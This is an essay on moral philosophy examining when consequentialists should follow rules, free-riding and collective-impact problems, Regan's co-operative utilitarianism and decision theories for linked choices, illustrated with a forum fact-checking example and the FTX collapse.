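In *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, Cholbi calls a moral theory esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it. Such a theory may be consistent, but it fits badly with careful thinking. A forum member who skips checks on principle has to hide both the lapses and the reasoning behind them, so nobody can point out a mistake in either.

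### What happens when people misjudge exceptions

Suppose a person faces 100 situations in which breaking a rule might seem to do more good, but only five are genuine exceptions. A justified breach does 10 units of good, while an unjustified one does 100 units of harm because it hurts someone directly and damages trust. If the person judges each situation correctly 90 per cent of the time, they will on average recognise 4.5 of the five genuine exceptions and mistake 9.5 of the other 95 for exceptions. Their justified breaches will do 45 units of good and their unjustified ones 950 units of harm, so they will do 905 units worse than if they had never broken the rule.

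| Accuracy of judgment | Justified breaches | Unjustified breaches | Result compared with never breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 905 behind |
| 99% | 4.95 | 0.95 | About 46 behind |
| 99.5% | 4.975 | 0.475 | About 2 ahead |
| 99.9% | 4.995 | 0.095 | About 40 ahead |

With these stakes, people who judge case by case could lose far more than the 50 that even perfect judgment would gain.

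Smart could accept this argument, because under it nobody has to keep a rule when they know that breaking it would do more good. The argument is that people seldom know this. At 90 per cent accuracy, only 4.5 of the 14 breaches are justified, so when this person concludes that a breach is justified, the chance of being right is about one in three. It would have to be more than ten in 11 for the breach to be worthwhile. An act consequentialist who knew these figures would keep the rule every time, even when breaking it seemed clearly better.

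If a justified breach gained 1,000 units instead of 10, someone with 90 per cent accuracy would come out 3,550 units ahead by judging each case. This helps to explain why a rule against lying can be worth breaking to save a life but not in a dispute over money. The case for firm rules therefore depends on how well people judge, how often genuine exceptions arise and how much is at stake, all of which vary between rules and between people.

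People can also improve their accuracy by asking others. Suppose someone breaks the rule only if two friends, who are also right 90 per cent of the time, independently agree. They will then make about 3.6 justified breaches and 0.1 unjustified ones, for a net gain of 27. Friends with the same biases will help much less, and someone who wants to keep a breach secret cannot ask many people.

The same reasoning applies to the healthy forum, even when a member feels certain that it is nowhere near collapse. If one in 1,000 of these judgments were about a forum that was actually on the brink, each lapse would lose 100 minutes on average, ten times what it saves.

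### Two levels of moral thinking

People also tend to misjudge exceptions in their own favour. Smart's example was an unhappily married man who exaggerates his misery and underestimates the harm a divorce would do to his children. Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, warned that people "cook" their moral thinking in this way, for instance by persuading themselves that a lie that gets them out of trouble will do others very little harm.

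Hare imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who could see all the consequences of an act at once and choose as an act consequentialist would. He contrasted the archangel with the prole, named after the lower class in George Orwell's *1984*, who cannot reason this way and has to rely on principles learned from others. Real people are partly like each. They need intuitive thinking, which follows fairly simple principles, for most of life, and critical thinking to choose those principles and to decide what to do when two of them conflict. Hare thought philosophers could not tell people how often to think critically, because that depends on how far people can trust themselves.

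Hare would choose principles by looking at the effects of teaching them, giving more weight to common situations than to rare ones. He compared this to deciding whether to wear a seat belt. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 per cent, it is rational to wear one, even though a driver without a belt may occasionally be thrown clear of a burning car. Hare thought philosophers who reject a moral principle because of a rare or imaginary case make the same mistake as drivers who refuse to wear belts because their car might catch fire.

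But a driver cannot tell in advance what kind of crash to expect, whereas someone tempted to lie knows a good deal about the situation. The seat belt example shows that a general policy can be best when people cannot recognise the exceptions. The error calculation shows that this can be true even when people usually recognise them.

Hare objected to calling his principles "rules of thumb" because engineers feel no guilt about ignoring a rule of thumb, while well-brought-up people feel guilty about breaking a promise, even when they ought to break it. He imagined smuggling a woman out of East Germany in his luggage and lying to the guards about it. He would be sure that he ought to lie but would still feel guilty, and he thought he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt.

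Hooker makes the best principles the test of what is right. Hare instead thought that the right act is whatever the archangel would choose, and that ordinary people are most likely to find it by following good principles.

### Common sense for people with unusual aims

In 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also wrote on considerateness, used similar reasoning in an essay on everyday longtermism. Longtermists think people should base their choices mainly on the effects on the distant future. This seems to give little guidance on everyday matters, since nobody can foresee how holding a door will affect people 1,000 years from now. Cotton-Barratt recommended that longtermists try to improve the decisions people make around them, while keeping to common-sense morality by being reliable, considerate and careful not to mislead.

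One of Cotton-Barratt's reasons, offered as speculation, was that common-sense norms have probably survived partly because they were good for the societies that kept them, and that norms chosen for their long-term effects would probably look similar. This reason is weak by itself, because norms can also survive because they benefit powerful people, as the norms that supported slavery did.

A stronger reason applies to people who think strategically about doing good. They look for positions where their acts have large effects, so their mistakes have large effects too. In the error calculation, someone whose breaches mattered ten times as much would end up 9,050 behind instead of 905. Common-sense morality is a safeguard against such mistakes. Keeping to it is also a convincing sign of good intentions, because selfish people give up more by doing so than unselfish people do, though Cotton-Barratt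 doubted that this alone would make it worthwhile.

One commenter on the essay imagined a recruiter who wants to hire a candidate without the formal qualifications. The recruiter trusts her own instincts but would not trust the instincts of 100 people in a similar position, partly because they might disadvantage minorities without anyone noticing. So she follows the procedure. This seems reasonable unless she has evidence, such as a record of successful appointments, that she judges candidates better than the other 100 would. Her confidence in her instincts is not enough, because most of the others are presumably confident in theirs.

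### Should consequentialists bind themselves?

*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* makes a more radical proposal. A side constraint is a limit on what a person may do that holds even when crossing it would do more good. The argument begins with two equally skilled surgeons in a city that is short of organs for transplant. Andrew finds murder unthinkable. Bob would not kill a patient for organs either, but only because he thinks the risk of discovery is too great. Most people would rather have Andrew operate on them, because Bob might kill them if he decided, rightly or wrongly, that he could get away with it. If Bob wants patients to trust him, he has a reason to become more like Andrew.

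This benefit depends on whether other people can tell the two surgeons apart. A commenter asked why Bob should not pretend to be like Andrew, since they would almost always act alike. Another replied that people discuss their moral views and read one another well enough to get at least weak evidence of who is trustworthy. That seems right among friends and colleagues but doubtful among strangers on a forum, who cannot tell whether a poster checks figures out of conviction or fear of being caught.

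It is also unclear how Bob could adopt the constraint. It would have to be almost impossible to give up, because patients would not feel much safer if a clever argument might make him drop it. But people cannot decide to find something unthinkable, just as they cannot make themselves believe in God because the belief would be useful. The practical suggestion is that they stop overriding the moral feelings they already have. Other consequentialists may prefer integrity, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes as making each choice as if it showed everyone what kind of person one is.

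In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) gives consequentialists a reason to care about motives even when nobody else can detect them. Some good things exist only if a person acts from the right disposition. If Ann visits Ben only because she has calculated that this is the best use of her afternoon, he gets her company but not her friendship. Pettit says the same of respect, which is important for civility, so someone who is polite only when it is useful may appear respectful without actually giving respect.

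### The collapse of FTX

Many people saw the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 as a test of these ideas. Neumeister (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* that customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. The court found that Bankman-Fried had told customers their money was safe while he spent it on property, political donations and investments.

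Caroline Ellison, who had helped run Sam Bankman-Fried's hedge fund, testified in 2023 that he called himself a utilitarian and did not accept rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal", as Godoy and Cohen report in *Sam Bankman-Fried played by his own rules, Caroline Ellison testifies*. Futurism reports that she also said his attitude had made her more willing to lie and steal. If so, his secrecy protected him from customers but did not stop his conduct from spreading, because a large fraud usually needs helpers, who cannot help without learning that the rules no longer apply.

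Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) blamed "profound philosophical errors" for the collapse of FTX. On this kind of account, Bankman-Fried was a naive consequentialist who counted the good that money could do but neglected the indirect harm of getting it dishonestly. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) notes that the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped to found effective altruism, seems to have influenced the direction of Bankman-Fried's career.

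Other people doubt that philosophy had much to do with it. Futurism also reported that Bankman-Fried had admitted the "ethics stuff" was "mostly a front". Ellison had a motive for stressing his influence over her, since she had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors. Some effective altruists thought their movement was exaggerating its own importance, since FTX had spent more on naming rights for an e-sports team than on all its donations to effective altruism. Many people with no interest in moral philosophy have also spent their customers' money.

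Consequentialists can also point out that their theory condemns Bankman-Fried's fraud because it did so much harm. Fortune (2023) reported that his rejection of ordinary rules set him apart from other utilitarians, and Sidgwick, Smart and Hare all thought that people should usually follow such rules. These points defend the theory, but the criticism is about what happens when fallible people try to apply it. One effective altruist complained that whenever somebody raised this danger, others replied that nobody reasoned so naively.

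A single case cannot show how often consequentialist reasoning leads to fraud, because that would require a comparison with other people who had similar opportunities. It is also unclear whether Bankman-Fried was sincere. If he was, a clever person with billions of dollars at stake badly misjudged an exception, which is the mistake the error calculation describes. If he was not, his declared aims were a poor guide to his character, and people who dealt with him would have done better to ask whether he kept ordinary rules.

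### Can a rule be firm if it is only useful?

Hare wanted people to feel bound by principles that, when they think critically, they regard as means to good results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Hare describes a mere rule of thumb as "a paper shield against temptation". Williams objected that a person cannot see a situation as an honest person sees it and also regard honesty as a device for producing good results. Hare replied that a commander in battle can think about tactics, the aim of victory and the principles of war all at once. But a commander follows those principles only as long as they help to win, so the comparison suits rules of thumb better than it suits honesty.

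A person can be firm without deceiving themselves, though, if they accept that exceptions exist but refuse to look for them. Someone who has given up drinking may believe that one glass at a wedding would probably do no harm, and still refuse it without considering whether this wedding is an exception, because they know they judge such questions badly, especially with a glass in front of them. A forum member can believe that many lapses are harmless and still check every figure, because harmless lapses are hard to tell from harmful ones. The member can say this openly, and remembering it does not weaken the rule.

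This kind of firmness can produce the wrong act. Smart expected to keep the desert-island promise out of habit, although he thought the hospital should have the money. Derek Parfit called such cases "blameless wrongdoing", because the person acts wrongly from motives it would be wrong to lose.

But in the case Smart described, one knows for certain that breaking the rule would do more good, so doubts about one's judgment are no reason to keep it. Someone who cares only about results then has no reason left to keep the rule. A forum member who was certain that skipping a check would do no harm, but checked anyway, would also have to care about something else, such as fairness to the members who spend ten minutes on every check.

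## Is it wrong to free-ride, and should one comply when others do not?

Suppose Ann and Ben both post unchecked figures on the healthy forum. Ann wants reliable figures without the trouble of helping to produce them. Ben would happily spend ten minutes on a check that helped someone, but he believes his own check would help no one, so he visits a lonely neighbour instead.

Anyone who counts everybody's interests equally can condemn Ann. In the steady version of the example, her check would save the readers 19.8 minutes, and she skips it only because none of those minutes are hers. Ben is harder to answer because he already counts everybody's interests equally.

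### What is the chance of tipping the balance?

Ben knows that his lapse will probably do no harm, but he doesn't know that it will do none. In the threshold version, if there is more than a 1 in 10,000 chance that exactly 20 of the other 99 members are careless, he ought to check.

If Ben has no idea how many others are careless, he might treat every number from 0 to 99 as equally likely. The chance that exactly 20 are careless is then 1 in 100, so on average the group loses 1,000 minutes through his lapse and he saves ten. Even Ann, who cares only about her own possible loss of 1,000 minutes, could expect to lose as much time as she saved.

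But people who use a forum usually have some idea of how reliable it is. If each of the others has a 5 per cent chance of being careless, independently of the rest, the chance that exactly 20 are careless is about 7 in 100 million. The average loss from Ben's lapse is then less than a hundredth of a minute.

| Chance that each other member is careless | Chance that exactly 20 others are | Average cost to the group of one more lapse |
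|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 in 100 million | Under 0.01 minutes |
| 10% | 1 in 960 | 104 minutes |
| 20% | 1 in 10 | About 9,900 minutes |
| 30% | 1 in 115 | About 870 minutes |
| 40% | 1 in 71,000 | 1.4 minutes |

Ben ought to check whether the rate is between about 8 and 37 per cent. If it is lower, the forum will almost certainly survive without him, and if it is higher, the forum will almost certainly collapse whatever he does.

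He also needs to be very confident of his estimate. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true rate is 20 per cent is enough on its own to raise the average time lost per lapse to about ten minutes, which cancels the time he saves. Lapses may also come in waves, as when news breaks and everybody posts in a hurry, which would make 20 lapses at once much more likely than in the table.

### Chickens and T-shirts

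In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argued that calculations like these normally favour doing one's part. His main example is buying factory-farmed chickens. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A shopper who buys one will probably change nothing, but has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more. On average, the purchase makes one more chicken suffer. The shopper doesn't need to know the crate size, because with crates of 100 there would be a 1 in 100 chance of causing an order for 100.

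Kagan then made a small correction, that only the day's total matters, not the shopper's place in the queue. If 150 people buy chickens, each of them makes a difference, because with one fewer buyer the butcher would order five crates instead of six. If 67 people do, nobody makes a difference, not even the fiftieth, since the next customer would have been the fiftieth instead.

He applied the same reasoning to any group of n people whose acts together do more harm than good. Each has a 1 in n chance of triggering the harm, so on average each act does more harm than good. For 100 people and a loss of 100,000 minutes, the average harm is 1,000 minutes, the same as when Ben knew nothing about the other members. If this always worked, act consequentialists would never need to ask "What if everyone did that?", because the expected effects of a single act would give the answer. Kagan conceded that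 a shopper who learned that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day would have no such reason to refrain, but he thought that shoppers hardly ever know this.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, replied that people can be nearly sure of making no difference without knowing exactly how many others are doing the same thing. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, each customer has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing Richard to print 5,000 more, or one more shirt on average. But sales have never been close to 18,000, so the real chance is tiny and the average effect is close to zero.

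Budolfson thinks the meat trade works similarly. Shops and wholesalers always have some unsold meat, which may end up as dog food, and this buffer absorbs the effect of one shopper's decision. He thinks the size of the buffer matters less than how sure people can be that it exists. The same is true of elections, where a single vote is extremely unlikely to matter if one candidate has a reliable lead.

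The healthy forum has a buffer of 15 further lapses. Kagan's reasoning is right for a member who knows nothing about the state of the forum, and Budolfson's for a member with good evidence that it is healthy, so their disagreement is largely about how much people usually know.

A blog post, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), argues that buffers don't create a conflict between what is best for one person to do and what is best for a group to do. If a buffer is a good reason for one consequentialist not to bother, it is an equally good reason for consequentialists as a group. On the healthy forum, the buffer is a good reason for 15 members to stop checking, but not for all 95 who now check. If all 95 relied on the same estimate, it would become false and the forum would collapse. Ben can therefore rely on an estimate of 5 per cent only if he has reason to think that few others will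 do the same.

### Differences too small to notice

One curt remark may not noticeably change how pleasant a forum is, although 1,000 would make it miserable. Kagan considered a harsher example, adapted from Derek Parfit. Each of 1,000 people controls a switch that slightly increases the electric current passing through a victim. With all the switches on, the victim is in agony but can't feel the difference that any one switch makes. If no switch makes any difference to the pain, nobody has even a small chance of making things worse, so an appeal to probability doesn't help.

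Kagan argued that many acts can't together cause pain if none of them makes a difference. With no switches on, the victim would say they were not in pain, and with all of them on, they would say they were. If no single switch ever changed how the victim felt, that answer could never change. So at least one switch must make a difference, and each person has some chance of controlling it. By the same reasoning, at least one curt remark must make a reader enjoy the forum less.

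If 1,000 curt remarks spoil a forum in 20 noticeable steps, each remark has about a 1 in 50 chance of causing a step. Budolfson's objection is weaker here than when there is a single distant threshold, because the next step is never much more than 50 remarks away and members can rarely predict the number of remarks that precisely.

Kagan allowed that people might miss a very small difference when they compare two states directly. The only sign of it might be that the victim reports mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of ten. Gunnemyr objects that a threshold of this kind need not be perceptible, so someone who thinks only perceptible differences matter can't assume that crossing it does harm. Kagan's conclusion is therefore easier to accept for people who think any difference in how someone feels matters, even one that person can't detect.

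Julia Nefsky, another of Kagan's critics, rejects the assumption that an act has to make a difference to be worth doing. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she explained that an act can help to bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it. But the act must make progress towards the result, and a superfluous contribution does not. Roughly, a contribution is not superfluous as long as the result might still fail to come about for lack of such contributions. Ben's check therefore helps if his forum might collapse for lack of checks, even if it later turns out that the forum would have survived anyway, but it is superfluous if the forum is certain to survive.

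Other philosophers doubt that Nefsky's account solves the problem. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that it fails to meet three conditions Nefsky herself set for a solution, and another critic questions it in *What Is the Point of Helping?*. If someone checks in order to save the forum, it's unclear how helping serves that aim if it makes no difference to whether the forum survives. Nefsky's account also can't explain why Ben should check when he is certain that the forum is safe.

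### The duty of fair play

Fairness might explain why free-riding is wrong. In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that when people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls called this the duty of fair play, and in *A Theory of Justice* he limited it to just arrangements whose benefits a person has voluntarily accepted. Ben reads figures that other members have checked, so on this view he owes them his own checks and wrongs them if he lapses, even when the lapse leaves nobody worse off.

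Robert Nozick objected to Hart's principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns to run it, each spending a day playing records, telling stories and reading the news. Nozick thought you would not have to give up a day when your turn came, even if you had sometimes enjoyed listening from your window. He argued that people can't put others under an obligation by giving them things they never asked for, just as someone can't throw books into your house and then demand payment.

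This objection is not very convincing for the forum. Ben chose to join it and can leave at any time, so he has accepted its benefits in a way that Nozick's listener has not. The objection is much stronger for norms that cover a whole society, because people who live among honest and considerate strangers have no practical way to refuse the benefit.

Cullity tried to answer this difficulty in *Moral Free Riding* (1995). He agreed that some unrequested benefits create no debt. If elves secretly mend your shoes overnight, you don't have to pay their bill. But he denied that this is because you never accepted the repair. His reason was that almost everyone would be worse off if people generally had to pay for such services, because anybody could do them an unwanted favour and charge for it. By contrast, people generally gain from sharing the cost of things like clean water.

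According to Cullity, a person acts unfairly by not contributing to a shared practice of this kind if they benefit from it overall and have no legitimate moral objection to it. Honesty and care with evidence seem to meet these conditions almost everywhere. Civility meets them less reliably, because people whose neighbours are polite to them while denying them the vote have a legitimate objection to the local rules of politeness.

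It is also hard to explain why fairness should require effort that achieves nothing. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, raises a similar question about the view that people act wrongly by participating in what a group does. She argues that we first need to explain how one person's act matters to the result, and can then add other moral considerations. If Ben's check did nothing for the forum, the other members might seem to want it only so that he doesn't have it easier than they do.

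Defenders of fair play can reply that the forum needs most members to check, and that each of them could give Ben's excuse. His claim to be the one who skips the check is no better than theirs. If the members drew lots to decide who could skip, Ben would do nothing wrong by using an exemption he had won, but his mistake is to grant himself one. The wrong may be small, though, and a neighbour's real need could outweigh it.

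### When others do not do their share

The argument from fair play weakens as fewer people comply. Hart's right to demand compliance belongs to people who have done their part, so on a forum where everybody posts from memory, no member can complain that Ben does too.

The argument from consequences changes in a different way, because it depends on whether Ben's check can still save the forum. If exactly 20 others are careless, Ben may think it unfair that he has to check when they don't, but his check saves the group 100,000 minutes. If 40 others are careless, the forum will collapse whatever he does, so a check made to save it is wasted.

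In the steady version, the good each check does still outweighs the time it takes. But if Ben is the only one who checks, he spends ten minutes on every post and gets nothing back from the others, who use his figures. Most people in cooperation experiments contribute only if others do, so few in his position would keep checking for long.

### Joining with whoever is willing

In Regan's example, Whiff and Poof each have a button. If each does what is best given what the other is doing, they may get stuck at 6 units of good when they could have 10. If only one of them follows the best joint plan, they get nothing. Regan wanted a theory whose followers, whoever and however many they are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given how everybody else behaves. He called such a theory adaptable.

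Regan proved that a theory can't be adaptable if all it does is pick out the right acts. In the button example, if Poof refuses to push, the best Whiff can do is not to push either, so an adaptable theory has to count Whiff as following it. The same is true of Poof if Whiff refuses. So when neither pushes, both count as following the theory, yet together they produce 6 when they could have produced 10.

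Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, therefore also covers how people decide. Under it, people should be ready to take part in a joint effort, identify who else is ready and able, and find out how everyone else will behave. They should then work out the best plan for the willing group given that behaviour, and do their part in it. If Whiff and Poof are both willing and recognise this in each other, they both push. If Poof selfishly refuses, Whiff is in a group of one and should do whatever is best given Poof's refusal, as an act utilitarian would. Regan quotes the philosopher Colin Strang, who says that when a lifeboat needs a crew of two, a lone volunteer "can only stand and wait" but has done all that morality requires.

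Good intentions are not enough for co-operation. If Poof wants to help but wrongly believes that Whiff is selfish, Poof won't push, and then Whiff shouldn't either. People therefore have a reason to let others know that they are willing to co-operate.

Suppose all 100 members of the forum now post from memory and it is about to collapse. No member can save it by checking alone, so by act consequentialist standards each is right not to check. Suppose also that 85 of them would check if enough others did. On Regan's theory, they ought to find one another and all check, which would take 850 minutes and save 100,000. If only 79 were willing, at least 21 members would still post from memory and the forum would collapse. The 79 shouldn't spend time checking to save it, though they might look for an eightieth or start a new forum.

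Regan's theory and the generalisation argument differ on whether to comply when others do not. Regan imagined a lawn that 1,000 people have some reason to cross, and that could stand about 100 crossings. If 500 selfish people will cross it regardless, and will do all the damage that walking can do, someone who asks "What if everyone did that?" will still walk round the ruined grass. Regan thought that the other 500 might as well cross. On his view, people should take the behaviour of those who won't co-operate as fixed, but not that of their fellow co-operators. He compared co-operation to singing in a chorus, where singers have to listen to one another as well as know their own parts.

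The theory is difficult to apply because its full form requires people to check one another's reasoning repeatedly, dropping anyone who has made a mistake, until they agree on who is taking part. Regan suggested that in practice they could estimate how many others are willing to cooperate, guess what the rest will do and act accordingly. He also admitted that the theory would be impossible to follow in a few odd cases. For example, Whiff could not form a correct belief about Poof if Poof became unwilling whenever Whiff thought him willing, and willing whenever Whiff thought him unwilling.

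Conditional promises make it easier to identify people who are willing to comply, without anyone risking wasted effort. For example, members could sign a statement that they will check their figures once 80 people have signed.

The 15 members who refused to sign would still enjoy the forum that the other 85 had saved. Regan's theory gives the 85 no reason to object, since under it only the amount of good they do matters, not who makes the effort. People who believe in fair play would say that the 15 act wrongly, but it would be foolish to let the forum collapse just to deny them the benefit. The 85 could instead require sources from everyone who posts.

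### Honesty and civility among people who lack them

People sometimes live or work among others who lie, repeat rumours or insult one another. Regan's theory would excuse them from effort that is useful only if enough others join in, but not from acts that do enough good on their own.

Where lying is common, people distrust true claims too. Suppose readers on a dishonest forum believe only one claim in ten. In the steady version of the example, a check would then save them about 2 minutes instead of 19.8, which is less than the ten minutes it takes. But a poster who links to the source lets distrustful readers see that the claim is sound, which may restore much of the value of checking. The link also helps other honest members recognise an ally.

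When other people lie, it makes sense to trust them less, but usually not to lie to them in return, since honest onlookers would lose trust too. Honest people can protect themselves by saying less. A seller bargaining with dishonest buyers, for example, can decline to reveal the lowest price they would accept.

A general practice can change what words mean. If every seller in a market asks 20 per cent more than they would accept, buyers who hear a price of £120 understand that the seller would accept £100. A seller who asks for £100 and won't take less leads buyers to think that about £83 would be enough. Asking for £120 may then deceive nobody. This defence covers only practices that everybody present understands, so it would not excuse quoting £120 to a tourist who took the price literally.

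The reason to be civil depends less on what most people do, because an insult hurts its target even in a group where insults are common. Refraining from insults also takes very little effort, though a polite person in rude company may look weak. But much of the value of patient argument depends on whether the other person is willing to listen. Someone whose careful replies have been ignored several times can reasonably stop and spend the time on members who do listen.

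Regan's theory still requires people to stay ready to co-operate. Someone who gives up trying to improve a careless or quarrelsome forum ought to start again when enough other members seem willing to join in.

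## Can a person choose as if choosing for everyone like them?

Regan's co-operators have to find one another before they can act together. Members of a large forum often can't, because they post at different hours and never discuss whether they check their figures. But some of them probably think about checking in similar ways and so tend to make the same decision. Their choices are then linked, although no choice causes another. If a member who decides to skip a check can infer that 29 others are skipping theirs for the same reason, it is unclear whether that member should weigh the effects of one lapse or of 30.

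### Two people who reason alike

The simplest case involves two people. Greene and Levinstein imagine Aomame and her psychological twin in separate rooms, unable to communicate. If both cooperate, they get $5 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, that person gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Aomame cares only about her own money.

Suppose she thinks there is a probability q that her twin will make the same choice as she does. She can then expect 5q dollars if she cooperates and q + 10(1 − q), or 10 − 9q, dollars if she defects. Cooperating has the higher expectation when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If q is 90 per cent, she can expect $4.50 from cooperating and $1.90 from defecting.

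Under causal decision theory, people should choose the act that will bring about the best results. Aomame should still defect, because nothing she does can affect what happens in the other room. If her twin cooperates, defecting gets her $10 instead of $5, and if her twin defects, $1 instead of nothing. The twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1. Standard act consequentialism also normally relies on causal decision theory, but it counts everyone's good instead of one person's.

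Some philosophers think that this ignores a real connection. Carlsmith, in *Can you control the past?*, argues that two exact copies of one computer program can in a sense control each other even when they are light-years apart. People are not copies of one another, but according to *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, it is enough for two people to share the part of their reasoning that settles the decision. Two forum members with different tempers and politics could therefore have this connection when deciding whether to check a figure.

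### Three decision theories

Evidential decision theory holds that people should choose the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Aomame's cooperating would be good evidence that her twin is cooperating, so under this theory she should cooperate, as the calculation with q suggests. But the theory also implies that people should act for the sake of evidence when they can't affect the outcome. Suppose a gene protects people from kidney disease and also inclines them to take vitamins, which do nothing for their kidneys. Taking vitamins is then a sign of healthy kidneys, so under the theory someone who wants healthy kidneys should take them.

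Greene and Levinstein give Molly, the voter who would rather stay at home, a similar problem. She thinks Stephen would be the better president, but she also thinks he will probably win only if a severe economic depression is already on its way. If she votes, people like her are probably voting too, so Stephen is more likely to win, which is evidence that a depression is coming. Suppose her voting raises the probability of both by 20 percentage points, his victory would do 10 units of good and a depression would do 100 units of harm. Under evidential decision theory, voting has an expected gain of 2 units and an expected loss of 20, so Molly should stay at home. But she and her fellow supporters have no effect on whether the depression comes.

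Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed functional decision theory, which avoids both mistakes. Under this theory, people should ask what would happen if their way of deciding led to one choice instead of another. Aomame's twin decides the same way she does, so if that way of deciding led to cooperation, both would cooperate. Aomame should therefore cooperate. How Molly and people like her decide doesn't affect the economy, so Molly should count the 2 units and ignore the 20.

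All three theories multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results, but they use different probabilities. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of the outcome given that the person performs the act. Causal decision theory uses the probability that the outcome would occur if the person performed the act. Functional decision theory uses the probability that the outcome would occur if the person's decision procedure produced the act. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares object that the evidential theory takes spurious correlations seriously, while the causal theory dismisses some correlations that matter.

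| | Aomame and her twin | Molly, if Stephen's victory is a sign of depression | Molly, if she is certain that the others will vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Defect | Stay at home | Stay at home |
| Evidential | Cooperate | Stay at home | Stay at home |
| Functional | Cooperate | Vote | Vote |

The last column shows that the theories also differ when Molly already knows what the other supporters will do. Her own vote is then no evidence about them, so the evidential theory gives her no reason to vote. Under functional decision theory, she must still imagine their decisions changing with hers. Greene and Levinstein count this as an advantage, since people who ask "What if everyone did that?" want to do their part even when sure others will do theirs.

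### Act consequentialism with linked choices

Greene and Levinstein combine functional decision theory with an impartial view of what is good, and call the result generalised act consequentialism. The right act is still the one with the best expected consequences, but those consequences include the effects of what similar people would do if their reasoning led to the same choice. When Molly asks what would happen if everyone stayed at home, "everyone" means the supporters of Stephen who decide roughly as she does, not Leopold's supporters.

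Their boycott example has the same structure as the threshold version of the forum. Jimmy wants a can of cola from a company whose mine is making local people ill. The digging causes the illness, so selling a little less cola would help nobody. Only a boycott large enough to make the mine unprofitable would help, and Jimmy can't bring one about alone. A standard act consequentialist in his position would buy the can. A generalised one would ask what would happen if everyone who reasoned the same way refused to buy it. There may be a fair chance that the company would then close the mine, and that chance is worth much more than the pleasure of many cans of cola.

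The theory also allows harmless exceptions. One visitor can take a pebble from a beautiful beach without damaging it, but the beach would suffer if a great many people did the same. If few people like the visitor will ever come, the visitor may take one. If the visitor then learns that a new road will bring crowds who also want pebbles, taking one is immediately ruled out, whereas a rule consequentialist might have to wait for a new generation to learn a new rule.

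Sometimes similar people should do different things. Greene and Levinstein imagine Umberto, who is deciding whether to have children. He thinks about half the population decides as he does, and that if more than a third of that half have children, there will be an environmental catastrophe. The theory can't recommend that all of them have children, and it would be a pity if none did. Umberto could therefore adopt the rule of having children only if his wish for them is among the strongest third. This works well if people can judge how their wishes compare with others', but if most of them think they belong in the top third, the catastrophe happens anyway.

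### Who counts as similar?

Suppose that five of the forum's 100 members are already careless and that more than 20 careless members would destroy it. The table shows what happens if a member who now checks, together with everyone who reasons the same way, stops checking.

| Members who reason alike | Careless members if they all lapse | Effect on the group | Verdict on lapsing |
|---|---|---|---|
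| 1 | 6 | Saves 10 minutes | Right |
| 10 | 15 | Saves 100 minutes | Right |
| 15 | 20 | Saves 150 minutes | Right |
| 16 | 21 | Saves 160 minutes, loses 100,000 | Wrong |
| 30 | 35 | Saves 300 minutes, loses 100,000 | Wrong |

The verdict therefore depends on who counts as similar, which Greene and Levinstein leave open. It could be only people with exactly the same decision procedure, everyone who makes decisions at all, or some group in between. They suggest choosing whichever degree of similarity fits our moral convictions, and say that the technical details still need working out. If similarity is defined so narrowly that hardly anybody resembles Jimmy, they accept that he may buy the cola.

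Under the theory, 30 members who reason alike need not all check every time. If each skipped a check at random one time in five, they would save 60 minutes between them on average. They would lose about five minutes on average from the risk, about 1 in 19,000, that more than 15 would skip at once. Like Smart's proposal that people leave such choices to chance, this policy is slightly better than constant checking for anyone who knows all the numbers.

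Linked choices can give even selfish people a reason to check. In the steady version of the example, a member who cares only about her own time should check if more than 50 other members would stop checking if she stopped, because stopping would lose her more than the ten minutes it saved.

Choosing a degree of similarity to fit our convictions seems as arbitrary as Hooker's choice of a 90 per cent acceptance rate. Someone who thinks a harmless lapse is permissible can say that ten members are similar, someone who disagrees can say 30, and the theory gives no way to settle the argument. It does have the advantage that how people reason is partly a matter of fact, so we can look for evidence about it. In the fishing experiments by Levine and colleagues, 27 per cent of participants changed their verdict according to how many people wanted the new hook. If a similar share of a forum's members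 all lapsed together, that would be enough to destroy the forum, although judging someone else's fishing is not the same as deciding whether to check a figure.

If similarity is a fact that members are unsure about, they should usually check. Suppose a member thinks that ten people reason alike, but allows a 1 in 500 chance that 30 do. If all those who reason alike lapse, the group saves about 100 minutes and loses about 200 on average. The savings and losses would be equal if the chance were about 1 in 1,000. A small doubt matters here because the possible loss is so large, as it does with the chance that a single lapse tips the balance.

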